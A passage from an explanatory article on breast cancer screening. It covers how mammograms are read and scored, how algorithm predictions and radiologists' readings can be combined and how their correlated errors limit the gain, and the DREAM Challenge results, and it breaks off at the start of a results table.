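# Combining machine-learning predictions with radiologists' readings in breast cancer screening

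## How is a screening mammogram read, and how is a reading scored?

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms, taken to find breast cancer early, when treatment works best. Many countries run public screening programmes. England invites women from 50 up to their 71st birthday every three years, while Norway and Denmark invite women aged 50 to 69 every two years. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000.

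Trained readers, mostly radiologists, examine screening mammograms. Machine-learning software can now examine them too, and researchers have asked whether combining an algorithm's prediction with a radiologist's judgement finds cancer more accurately than either alone. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a central test, the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an international competition with more than 1,100 participants. Understanding that study and later ones requires knowing how screening works and what its accuracy measures count.

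### From the images to a decision

The standard examination consists of two X-ray images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Many American clinics now use tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes exposures from several angles and a computer uses them to build images of thin slices of the breast. Either way, the reader looks for masses, specks of calcium, distorted tissue and differences between the two breasts.

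The reader decides whether the woman can wait until her next screening or should be recalled, meaning asked back for the tests needed to diagnose or rule out cancer. Under England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, those tests are further imaging (usually mammography and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if needed, a needle biopsy. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of 461,818 women in Germany, about 42 of every 1,000 women screened were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have cancer.

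So roughly six in seven recalls were false alarms, which caused needless worry and, for some women, a needless biopsy. NHS England also warns that screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman but are treated anyway. The usual accuracy measures don't capture this second harm, because detecting such a cancer counts as a success.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram (single reading). Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, measured ordinary American practice across 2.3 million examinations. Radiologists recalled 8.3% of women and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations with tomosynthesis, compared with 10.3% and 5.3 with standard digital mammography. Individual radiologists vary a good deal. In registry figures from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's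 *Performance Measures*, 94.3% of radiologists who read tomosynthesis were within the range experts accept for catching cancers, but only 72.1% were within the range for avoiding false alarms.

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammogram. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading, with a consensus meeting or arbitration for disagreements. In Norway, two radiologists independently give each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give 1, the woman goes back to routine screening. If either gives 2 or more, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her, and a third radiologist joins them if they cannot agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and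 colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women screened this way. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 19,780 women and dismissed 30,242, of whom 117 had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 23% had looked suspicious to only one of the two readers, which is the basic argument for having a second reader.

Other countries settle disagreements differently. In Denmark, a third reader, usually one of the most experienced, sees both earlier decisions and makes the final one. England's image-reading guidance, *Breast screening*, requires double reading and allows only a consultant-level third reader to arbitrate alone.

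### From a score to a flag

A mammogram algorithm outputs a number. In the DREAM Challenge, each algorithm estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a woman was to be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Commercial products use their own scales. Lunit Insight gives each image an abnormality score from 0 to 100%, and *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) used the highest score among a woman's images as the score for her whole examination. Transpara, another widely used product, rates an examination from 0 to 10.

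An examination is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold, and small changes in that threshold matter. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran the Transpara software on 257,671 Danish screening examinations with two thresholds. At 9.57 it caught the same share of cancers as the first of the two human readers, and at 9.71 it correctly cleared the same share of cancer-free women as that reader. Raising the threshold by 0.14 on a ten-point scale cut the share of women flagged from 4.0% to 2.7%, and the share of cancers caught from 63.7% to 58.6%.

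A threshold that suits one set of mammograms may be badly wrong for another. Kühl and colleagues needed a Lunit score of about 80 to match Danish first readers, who flagged 2.8% of women. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of the same product at the developer's recommended threshold of 10. It used 600 difficult cases from the test that British readers take for quality assurance. Cancer was present in 27% of the breasts, and the average human reader wrongly recalled about a fifth of the cancer-free ones. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 brought the software's false alarms to about the same number as the readers' and raised the number of cancerous breasts it caught from 282 to 293, out of 318.

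A score of 80% on such a scale therefore does not mean an 80% chance of cancer. About 18% of the Danish women who scored above the thresholds near 80 had cancer. Both Danish teams chose their thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, so a clinic that adopted those thresholds could not count on getting the same balance.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. A radiologist, or an algorithm with a fixed threshold, flags 346.

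| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 298 | 346 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,642 | 9,654 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram is flagged, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram is not flagged, here 9,642 out of 9,940, or 97%. If every flag leads to a recall, the recall rate is 3.5%, and the positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, is 14%.

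The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers that screening finds per 1,000 women screened, here 4.8. It can be calculated without waiting for follow-up of the women who were sent home. But it also depends on how many of the women screened have cancer. England's higher rate (9.0 per 1,000, against 5 or 6 in the United States) does not mean that its readers are better, because women there wait three years between screenings and few of those screened are under 50.

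An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. If all 12 missed cancers in the example are diagnosed this way, the interval cancer rate is 1.2 per 1,000. These measures need to be read together. England's *Breast screening supporting information* (2026) warns that a very high positive predictive value may be a bad sign, because the service may be recalling only women with obvious cancers and missing small ones that are later diagnosed as interval cancers.

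A one-point change in specificity affects far more women than a one-point change in sensitivity, because 1% of the 9,940 women without cancer is about 99, while 1% of the 60 women with cancer is 0.6. In the Danish data, at the threshold that matched the first readers' sensitivity, Transpara's specificity was only 1.3 points lower than theirs, but this meant 3,369 more recalls, an increase of 48%.

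The same imbalance makes a study's estimate of sensitivity much less precise than its estimate of specificity. With 60 cancers, the 95% margin of error around a sensitivity of 80% is about ten points either way. With 9,940 cancer-free women, the margin around a specificity of 97% is about a third of a point. A study of this size could easily confirm a one-point gain in specificity but fail to detect a five-point loss in sensitivity.

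A missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall, but no formula determines how many unnecessary recalls are worth accepting to find one more cancer. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, the second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer.

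Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of cancer-free women flagged as the threshold is lowered. The AUC equals the chance that a random woman with cancer gets a higher score than a random woman without. The example has 60 × 9,940 = 596,400 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and an AUC of 0.90 means that the woman with cancer has the higher score in about 537,000 of them. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

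The AUC is useful for ranking algorithms but a poor guide to how they would perform in a clinic, since much of the area comes from thresholds that no programme would use. A specificity of 60%, for instance, would mean 3,976 false alarms among the 10,000 women. Also, a radiologist who only decides between recall and no recall gives a single point on the plot, not a curve. Schaffter and colleagues therefore set each algorithm's threshold so that its sensitivity equalled the radiologists', and then compared specificities.

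### Who counts as having cancer?

These calculations require knowing which 60 women have cancer. Studies count a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirms it within a set period after the screen, and as cancer-free otherwise. They usually get this information from a cancer registry. Schaffter and colleagues used a period of one year, as did Onega and colleagues, while the Norwegian and Danish studies used two. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes studies that counted only cancers found by screening and left out interval cancers.

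The choice moves the results a great deal. Danish double reading caught 73.9% of the cancers in the data of Elhakim and colleagues. Leave out the interval cancers that appeared in the second year, and the very same readings score about 90%. This is part of the reason why American radiologists' sensitivity of 87% looks so much better than the Danish first readers' 64%. (Another part is that the Americans recall three or four times as many women.)

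Verification bias also affects scoring, and it matters more for algorithms. It arises in studies of old mammograms because the radiologists' decisions determined who had a biopsy. Suppose an algorithm flags a woman with a tiny tumour whom both radiologists passed. She was not recalled, because the algorithm was not in use at the time. If the tumour causes symptoms within the follow-up period, it becomes an interval cancer and the algorithm's flag counts as correct. If the tumour is found only later, the records list her as cancer-free and the correct flag counts as a false alarm.

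In Kühl and colleagues' study, the comparison between Lunit's software and the first readers depended on which cancers were counted. On the standard count, both had a sensitivity of about 63%. The software caught 79% of the cancers found at screening, against the first readers' 85%, but those were by definition cancers that radiologists had spotted. It caught 23% of interval cancers, against the first readers' 7%. When the team also counted cancers from the next screening round and from up to seven years afterwards, both sensitivities fell, to 36% for the software and 32% for the first readers.

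That result probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat. A tumour found five years later may not have existed on the day of the mammogram, in which case the software flagged it by luck. Nobody checked whether the software had marked the right place, either. Elhakim and colleagues cite earlier work on an older version of Transpara. Among interval cancers that it had flagged and that were at least faintly visible, only 58% of the marks were in the correct spot. Location mattered less on the British test cases. When Taib and colleagues required a mark on the tumour itself, the software's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929 and the average reader's from 0.878 to 0.851.

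Studies of old mammograms probably underestimate the accuracy of algorithms, but nobody can determine by how much. Finding out would require giving every woman, including the healthy ones, an MRI scan and biopsies, which would be unethical. Trials in which an algorithm's flag can lead to a recall remove much of this bias.

### Three meanings of "AI plus radiologist"

People use this phrase for three quite different arrangements, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

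Combining predictions with readings can mean putting both into a formula. In the DREAM Challenge, the combined model calculated a new prediction from the scores of eight algorithms and the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 if the woman was recalled and 0 if not. The radiologists did not see the scores. Schaffter and colleagues call this kind of combination theoretical, and they did not study how the scores would have influenced the radiologists. Verification bias also favours such a formula over an algorithm alone, because one of the formula's inputs is the decision that sent women to biopsy.

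Combining predictions with readings can also mean that the software takes over some of the radiologists' work. It may replace one of two readers, with a human arbitrator deciding cases where it and the remaining radiologist disagree. Or its score may determine how many people read a mammogram (triage), and in some designs no human reads the lowest-scoring mammograms. These schemes are attractive largely because they save time, so they can be worthwhile even if they find no additional cancers.

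The last meaning is decision support, in which the radiologist sees the software's score or marks before deciding. Seeing them may make the radiologist's reading better or worse. The computer-aided detection software of the late 1990s worked this way and, as Schaffter and colleagues note, did not make radiologists more accurate. The European Commission's guidelines, as of July 2026, suggest AI support for double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. They rate the evidence for both recommendations as very uncertain.

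*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) groups 13 studies, with about a million screening examinations, by whether the software was used as an independent reader, for triage or for decision support. These uses can overlap. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's score determined how many readers each mammogram had, and readers of the higher-scoring mammograms also saw the software's marks, so the trial tested triage and decision support together.

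## Why might a radiologist and an algorithm do better together than either alone?

Combining a radiologist's reading with an algorithm's helps most when the two make different mistakes, because each can then make up for some of the other's errors. An algorithm that missed exactly the cancers that the radiologist misses would not help the radiologist find any of them. The gain also depends on how accurate each is and on the rule for combining their opinions into one decision.

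### Rules for merging two opinions

The simplest rules for combining the two readings need only a yes or a no from each reader. A programme can recall a woman if either the radiologist or the algorithm flags her mammogram ("either flags"), or only if both do ("both flag").

Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 85%, an algorithm has a sensitivity of 75%, and both have a specificity of 90%. (These are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic; European screening readers recall far fewer women.) Assume first that their errors are independent, so that a cancer the radiologist missed is no harder for the algorithm than any other. The radiologist misses 15% of cancers and the algorithm misses a quarter of those, so recalling every woman whom either reader flags misses only 3.75% of cancers, a sensitivity of 96.25%. But this rule clears a healthy woman only if both readers clear her, so specificity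 falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Recalling only the women whom both readers flag lowers sensitivity to 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%, and raises specificity to 99%.

Now suppose that the radiologist and the algorithm make mostly the same errors. Of every 100 cancers, the radiologist misses 15 and the algorithm misses 25, including 12 that both miss. "Either flags" then catches 88 cancers and "both flag" catches 72. If each raises 10 false alarms per 100 healthy women, 8 of them for the same women, the specificities are 88% and 92%. The radiologist alone catches 85 cancers with a specificity of 90%, so neither rule does much better.

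Overlap between the two readers' errors also affects how strongly their agreement suggests cancer. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a woman flagged by this radiologist has about a 5% chance of having it. If the algorithm also flags her, that chance rises to 28% when the readers' errors are independent but stays at about 5% when they share most of their errors.

Yes-or-no rules waste information, because a score barely above the threshold counts as much as a very high one. Averaging the two readers' scores avoids this, provided that both use the same scale. Stacking goes further and learns from past examinations how much weight each opinion deserves. The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

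log-odds of cancer = b₀ + b₁ × (algorithm's score) + b₂ × (radiologist's assessment)

Stacking has a strong theoretical justification. According to *Combining several screening tests*, the best way to combine test results is to calculate the probability of disease given all of them, because no other combination has a higher sensitivity at any specificity. For example, a programme that can recall 300 women will find the most cancers by recalling the 300 with the highest probability of cancer. Logistic regression is a method for estimating that probability. It also allows for overlap between the readers, which matters because departures from independence are "probably the rule rather than the exception", according to UCSF's textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*.

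### Why finding more cancers proves little

A programme that recalls every woman whom either the radiologist or the algorithm flags will find at least as many cancers as the radiologist alone, even if the algorithm is useless. If the programme ignored the algorithm and instead also recalled every woman for whom a coin came up heads, sensitivity would rise from 85% to 92.5%, but specificity would fall from 90% to 45%. The radiologist alone could also reach 92.5% sensitivity by recalling women on weaker suspicion, and would still clear about 81% of women without cancer.

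A fair test therefore holds sensitivity equal and compares specificities, as Schaffter and colleagues did. The table applies this test to the example. Its last column assumes the radiologist's ROC curve has the standard shape that two bell curves of equal width produce.

| Errors | Rule | Pair's sensitivity | Pair's specificity | Radiologist's specificity at that sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
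| Independent | Either flags | 96.3% | 81% | 70.5% |
| Independent | Both flag | 63.8% | 99% | 97.5% |
| Misses and false alarms mostly shared | Either flags | 88% | 88% | 87.3% |
| Misses and false alarms mostly shared | Both flag | 72% | 92% | 95.9% |
| Misses mostly shared, false alarms independent | Either flags | 88% | 81% | 87.3% |
| Misses mostly shared, false alarms independent | Both flag | 72% | 99% | 95.9% |

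If the radiologist and the algorithm make independent errors, recalling a woman when either flags her and recalling her only when both do are each better than relying on the radiologist alone. If their misses and false alarms both overlap heavily, the "either flags" rule gains less than a point and the "both flag" rule loses almost four. If they share their misses but not their false alarms, "either flags" finds three more cancers per 100 than the radiologist alone, but it is still worse than having the radiologist lower the threshold for recall, which would find the same number of cancers with about 630 fewer needless recalls per 10,000 women.

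Pairs of radiologists have shown a somewhat similar effect. Relias Media's *Double-reading mammograms may not be better* describes a 1996 study by Beam and colleagues, in which pairing radiologists raised the true-positive rate by 8% to 14% and the false-positive rate by 4% to 10%. In some pairs, false positives rose by much more than true positives.

In the Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the threshold. They replaced the first of two readers with Transpara, kept the original decisions of the second reader and the arbitrator, and simulated an arbitrator where none had been needed. With the threshold that matched the first readers' sensitivity, this arrangement found 46 more cancers than double reading, raising sensitivity from 73.9% to 76.2%. It also produced roughly 1,700 more false alarms, or about 37 for each extra cancer, though verification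 bias may inflate that figure. A second human reader in the Dutch study produced six or seven for each extra cancer. With the higher threshold, specificity stayed the same and sensitivity rose by only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Headlines tend to report the cancers that software finds and leave out its false alarms. Patient Care Online's *AI detects nearly one third of breast cancers previously undetected by radiologists*, which covers an American study of tomosynthesis, reports further down that the software correctly classed as negative only 55% of 4,400 examinations that radiologists had deemed cancer-free. Software that wrongly flags 45% of healthy women is bound to flag some of the missed cancers too.

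### How correlation limits the gain

If each reader gives every mammogram a score, a formula can express the overlap between them. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of women with cancer follow a bell curve of the same width centered on a higher score. A reader's strength, d, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The correlation, r, measures how closely the two readers' scores rise and fall together within each group. If r is 0, a healthy woman who gets an unusually high score from the radiologist is no more likely than other healthy women to get a high score from the algorithm.

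With the best possible weights, the strength of the merged score is given by:

(combined strength)² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives Su and Liu's more general version for any number of tests.

Take a radiologist of strength 2.0 (an AUC of 0.92) and an algorithm of strength 1.5 (0.86).

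| | Strength | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 2.00 | 0.921 | 76% |
| Pair, r = 0 | 2.50 | 0.961 | 89% |
| Pair, r = 0.4 | 2.14 | 0.935 | 80% |
| Pair, r = 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 76% |

Most of the gain has gone by r = 0.4, and none is left at 0.75. Rearranging the formula shows why:

(combined strength)² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The term r·d₁ is the part of the algorithm's strength that the radiologist's score already predicts. When r equals d₂/d₁, here 1.5/2.0, the radiologist's score predicts all of it, and the algorithm, as the weaker reader, adds nothing. Above that point the formula again gives a small gain, but only by giving the algorithm a negative weight, so that a higher score from the algorithm lowers the estimated risk. This is mathematically sound, because the algorithm's score then helps measure the noise that both readers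 share, but it would be strange to build into a screening programme.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived the same expression and then measured the correlation r. They had 145 people sort pictures of everyday objects, blurred by varying amounts of noise, into 16 categories and rate their confidence. Five neural networks sorted the same pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

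With those figures, adding the weaker algorithm helps almost as much as adding a second radiologist. A second radiologist of strength 2.0, correlated at 0.7 with the first, would raise the combined strength to 2.17, while the algorithm of strength 1.5, correlated at 0.4, would raise it to 2.14. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an algorithm need not match human accuracy to be useful.

"Complementarity" often means that a person with AI does better than either alone, as in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Steyvers and colleagues used a harder test, in which a person paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The mixed pair did so only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, was sometimes too inaccurate, and two people then did better than a person paired with it.

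Their experiment also shows that a yes-or-no answer leaves out useful information about confidence. On the noisiest pictures, the merged answer was right 67% of the time when the model used only the category each side had chosen. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised this to 70%, adding the networks' raised it to 74%, and adding both raised it to 75%. The combined model in the DREAM Challenge used only the recall decision from the radiologist, so its results may understate what a radiologist could contribute.

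### Ideal weights and learned weights

In the rearranged formula, the algorithm's contribution is a square, so it cannot be negative. Extra information never hurts when the weights are ideal, because a useless opinion gets a weight of zero, but it can hurt when the weights are poor.

Liu, Metz and Jiang (2005), in *Effect of correlation on combining diagnostic information from two images*, found that averaging the scores of two images of the same patient always raised the AUC above that of a single image. Taking the higher score (equivalent to "either flags") or the lower one ("both flag") helped only sometimes, although these rules did best more often as the correlation rose. Two images of one patient are likely to be about equally informative, but when one reader is clearly stronger than the other, averaging can do worse than the stronger reader alone. At r = 0.75, averaging the scores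 of the example's radiologist and algorithm gives an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.921 for the radiologist alone.

Treating the two opinions as independent when they overlap can also reduce accuracy. In the same example, it gives an AUC of 0.911. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. If the overlap is small, the person gains from even a weak AI. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse because shared evidence counts twice, and only a much better AI makes up for this. If it is large, AI assistance is never the best option, so the person should work alone until the AI is good enough to work alone. They also cite a 2025 result by Peng and colleagues that, except under restrictive conditions, nobody can guarantee an improvement without data on how the two opinions vary together. A mammography team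 therefore needs a set of examinations that both the radiologists and the algorithm have assessed.

Even weights learned from such data may not suit the next hospital. Suppose a team learns them where the radiologist's strength is 2.0, the algorithm's is 1.5, and r is 0.4. The best weights there count the radiologist twice as heavily as the algorithm. At a second hospital with different scanners, the algorithm's strength drops to 1.0, an AUC of 0.76. The merged score now has an AUC of 0.916, slightly below the radiologist's own 0.921, because the old weights count the algorithm too heavily, although it still adds information. In this example, the merged score is worse than the radiologist's alone once the algorithm's AUC falls below about 0.79, and algorithms can lose that much accuracy in a new population.

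Steyvers and colleagues assume in their theory that the strengths of the human and the AI, and the correlation between the two, are known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) drops that assumption and suggests that uncertainty about these quantities is one reason complementarity is hard to achieve in practice. It also notes that earlier experiments typically fail to find complementarity.

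### Do radiologists and algorithms miss the same cancers?

Radiologists and algorithms miss many of the same cancers, but their errors differ enough that combining them could help. In the Danish data of Kühl and colleagues, the Lunit software and the first readers had the same sensitivity but disagreed on 23% of the 2,033 cancers, compared with the roughly 46% expected if their errors had been independent. Each caught roughly 230 cancers that the other missed, and another 500 or so were missed by both.

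*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports on 454 South Korean women who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other. The software and the radiologists both detected 205 of the cancers on the mammogram. The software alone detected 66, and the radiologists alone detected 38. Neither detected the other 145, compared with about 85 expected if their errors were independent. The women were in follow-up care, which often included ultrasound, so the cancers differ from those in ordinary screening, but the rate of disagreement was again 23%.

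If the underlying scores follow bell curves, the Danish figure implies a correlation of about 0.7 among women with cancer, much higher than the 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues measured with everyday pictures. This may be partly because some cancers barely show on a mammogram, which makes them hard for any reader to detect.

The cancers that only radiologists catch seem to differ in kind from those that only the software catches. Among the Danish cancers of 10 mm or less, the first readers caught 69% and the software 62%. Among those of 21 to 50 mm, the first readers caught 46% and the software 56%. The software's advantage with larger tumours came entirely from interval cancers.

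van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked closely at 26 such cancers from earlier reader studies. The software had missed 15 that at least one radiologist had flagged, and it had caught 11 that at least one had passed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers that the software missed and 21 mm for those that the humans missed. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26. They judged the human-missed cancers very likely malignant in 32.5% of their ratings, against 19.5% for the software-missed ones. That difference could be chance in so small a sample. Still, it fits the idea that some human misses are lapses, where the tumour was visible and the reader overlooked it or dismissed it. A tireless second reader of any kind should be good at catching those.

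### False alarms overlap less

A University of California, Los Angeles study compared false alarms by Transpara and by radiologists on 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations. Each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of the falsely flagged examinations were flagged by both (Hall, 2025, *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives*). Both raised a false alarm on 71 examinations, compared with about 32 expected by chance, which implies a correlation of only about 0.3 among healthy women.

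So mammography looks most like the last two rows of the earlier table, with misses mostly shared and false alarms mostly separate. The "either flags" rule would have raised the share of healthy women recalled in Los Angeles from 10% to about 17%. A weighted score can make better use of the disagreement. When the correlation differs between women with and without cancer, Su and Liu's general formula in effect uses the average, here about 0.5. The example's radiologist and algorithm would then reach an AUC of about 0.93 together, compared with 0.92 for the radiologist alone. This rough estimate mixes two countries and two products, but it suggests a real and rather small gain.

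Radiologists and the software also raise false alarms over different things. In the Los Angeles study, 40% of the software's false findings were harmless specks of calcium, while 47% of the radiologists' were apparent masses. Of the women with software-only false alarms, 24% had dense breasts, compared with 57% of women with radiologist-only ones. The software marked 932 false findings in total, and the radiologists marked 315. Findings that both flagged were more often worth a closer look. Of those cases, 39% went on to biopsy, and 44% of the biopsies found high-risk lesions, which are not cancer but raise the risk of later cancer.

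Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found that algorithms in Norway also often wrongly flagged calcifications. They compared 120 mammograms that two algorithms had both placed in the riskiest 5%, from women who stayed free of cancer for up to six years, with 120 high-scoring mammograms that did show cancer. Calcifications alone triggered about 70% of the false alarms but accounted for 25% of the cancers. Those in the false alarms were usually faint specks without a clear shape. A mass with spikes radiating from it, a classic sign of cancer, was the finding in 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms.

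Two radiologists rated the false alarms from 120 women whom they knew to be healthy. When they could see each woman's earlier mammograms, they called 93% of the false alarms normal. Without the earlier images, they called only 58% normal and most of the rest probably benign. Calcium that has looked the same for years is rarely worrying, but the Lunit software in Kühl and colleagues' study did not use earlier mammograms. Some of the radiologist's independence from the algorithm therefore comes from seeing images that the algorithm does not use. An algorithm that also compared old and new images would probably raise fewer false alarms, but its errors might become more like the radiologist's.

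## What did the JAMA Network Open study of combined readings find?

The DREAM Challenge study found that, in both the United States and Sweden, combining several algorithms' scores with one radiologist's recall decision produced fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone, while catching the same share of cancers. In Sweden, however, two radiologists read each mammogram, and adding the algorithms to their joint decision made the results slightly worse.

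### How the competition worked

Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, and DREAM, an initiative that runs contests on biomedical problems, opened the competition in September 2016. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation offered up to $1.2 million in awards to teams that met set goals for reducing the recall rate (Imaging Technology News, 2016).

Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system in Washington State, supplied 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women, 952 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within a year. The organisers randomly assigned half of the data to training, 20% to a public leaderboard and 30% to the final test, which included 43,257 examinations and 283 women with cancer. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm supplied another 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women, 780 of whom had cancer. The organisers used the Swedish data only for testing.

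Mammograms are private medical records, so no participant saw any of them. Each team uploaded its software as a Docker image (a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run), and the organisers' system trained and tested it on the mammograms behind a firewall. Hiding the images also made the test fairer, because nobody could study the test images and adjust an algorithm to suit them. The organisers scored at most nine submissions per team on the leaderboard, which limited how far a team could improve its score there by trial and error.

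The algorithms could learn fairly little from the challenge data, because the records showed whether a breast had cancer but not where the tumour was, and a small tumour takes up a tiny part of a mammogram. Teams that also trained on other collections, with the tumours' positions marked, did significantly better. The French company Therapixel trained the winning program first on marked images and then on the challenge data. Dezső Ribli of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest adapted a general-purpose object detector and trained it only on marked images.

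### How well the algorithms did alone

The competition drew 126 teams from 44 countries, and 31 of them submitted an algorithm for the final test. Most of the algorithms performed poorly. The median AUC was 0.611, when random scores would give 0.5, and the best was 0.855. Schaffter and colleagues matched the best algorithm's sensitivity to the Kaiser radiologists' 85.9%. Its specificity was then 68.5%, so it flagged almost a third of the women without cancer, while the radiologists had flagged fewer than a tenth.

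In a second version of the contest, the algorithms could also use earlier mammograms and the clinical information that a radiologist would normally have. This hardly helped. The best AUC was 0.858, and specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity was slightly lower, at 66.3%. This is odd because the Norwegian radiologists relied heavily on earlier images to recognise false alarms. Schaffter and colleagues suspect that the teams did not make full use of the earlier mammograms. The data also included earlier mammograms for fewer than half of the Kaiser women, so the algorithms had less chance to learn from them.

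The algorithms ranked almost identically on the Swedish and American data (their AUCs had a correlation of 0.98), and the best algorithm scored higher on the Swedish data, with an AUC of 0.903. Schaffter and colleagues think cancers may have been easier to detect in the Swedish data because the women went longer between screenings, which presumably gave the tumours more time to grow.

The radiologist Claudia Mello-Thoms concluded that "AI is not there yet" in an editorial quoted in Radiology Business' *AI fails to beat radiologists in large study*. That was a fair reading of the results for the algorithms alone.

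### How the combined model works

From July to November 2017 the eight best teams worked together to improve their algorithms. Schaffter and colleagues then merged the algorithms' scores by stacking. They called the result the challenge ensemble method (CEM), and the version that also uses the radiologist's decision CEM+R. With eight algorithm scores, the CEM+R formula is:

log-odds of cancer = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₈s₈ + b₉R

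Here s₁ to s₈ are the algorithms' scores and R is the radiologist's decision (1 for a recall, 0 for none). CEM has the same form without the last term. (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, describe the published CEM as 11 models from six teams, probably because some teams contributed several models.)

The weights need some care. Algorithms trained for the same task give similar scores, and ordinary logistic regression copes badly with that. It may give one algorithm a large positive weight and a near-identical algorithm a large negative one, merely because the difference between them happened to fit the training data. Schaffter and colleagues therefore used elastic net regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that the fitting procedure tries to minimise:

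penalty = λ × [α × (sum of the weights' absolute values) + (1 − α)/2 × (sum of their squares)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its squared and absolute-value parts. The squared part penalizes large weights heavily, so similar algorithms tend to get similar weights. The absolute-value part can reduce an unhelpful algorithm's weight to zero. Schaffter and colleagues tuned the model by tenfold cross-validation. They fitted it on nine tenths of the training data, checked it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for checking. They used only American data for tuning, then ran the finished formulas once on each test set.

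Since R is either 0 or 1, the radiologist's decision does something quite simple. Write A for the weighted sum of the algorithms' scores, and suppose the hybrid flags a woman when her log-odds are above some threshold t. Then:

- if the radiologist recalled her, the hybrid flags her when A > t − b₀ − b₉
- if the radiologist did not recall her, the hybrid flags her when A > t − b₀

So CEM+R amounts to two thresholds on the same AI score, a low one for women the radiologist recalled and a high one for everyone else. It cancels the radiologist's recall if the score is very low and adds a recall if the score is very high.

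The Kaiser figures show why the gap between the thresholds has to be wide. Of every 10,000 examinations, about 65 were of women with cancer. The radiologists recalled about 1,000 women, of whom 56 had cancer, or one in 18. Among the 9,000 they did not recall, 9 had cancer, or one in 1,000. A woman they did not recall therefore needs a very high AI score to be a better candidate for recall than a woman they did.

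Suppose the hybrid cancels 200 of the 1,000 recalls, including 2 women with cancer, and adds 50 women whom the radiologist passed, also including 2 with cancer. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the American result. The hybrid still finds 56 cancers, so its sensitivity is the same as the radiologist's, while false alarms fall from 944 to 794. However, it misses cancer in two women whom the radiologist would have recalled and finds it in two others whom the radiologist would have missed.

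### The American results

All the figures in this table are for a sensitivity of 85.9%. The last column applies each specificity to 10,000 examinations with 65 cancers.

| | AUC | Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
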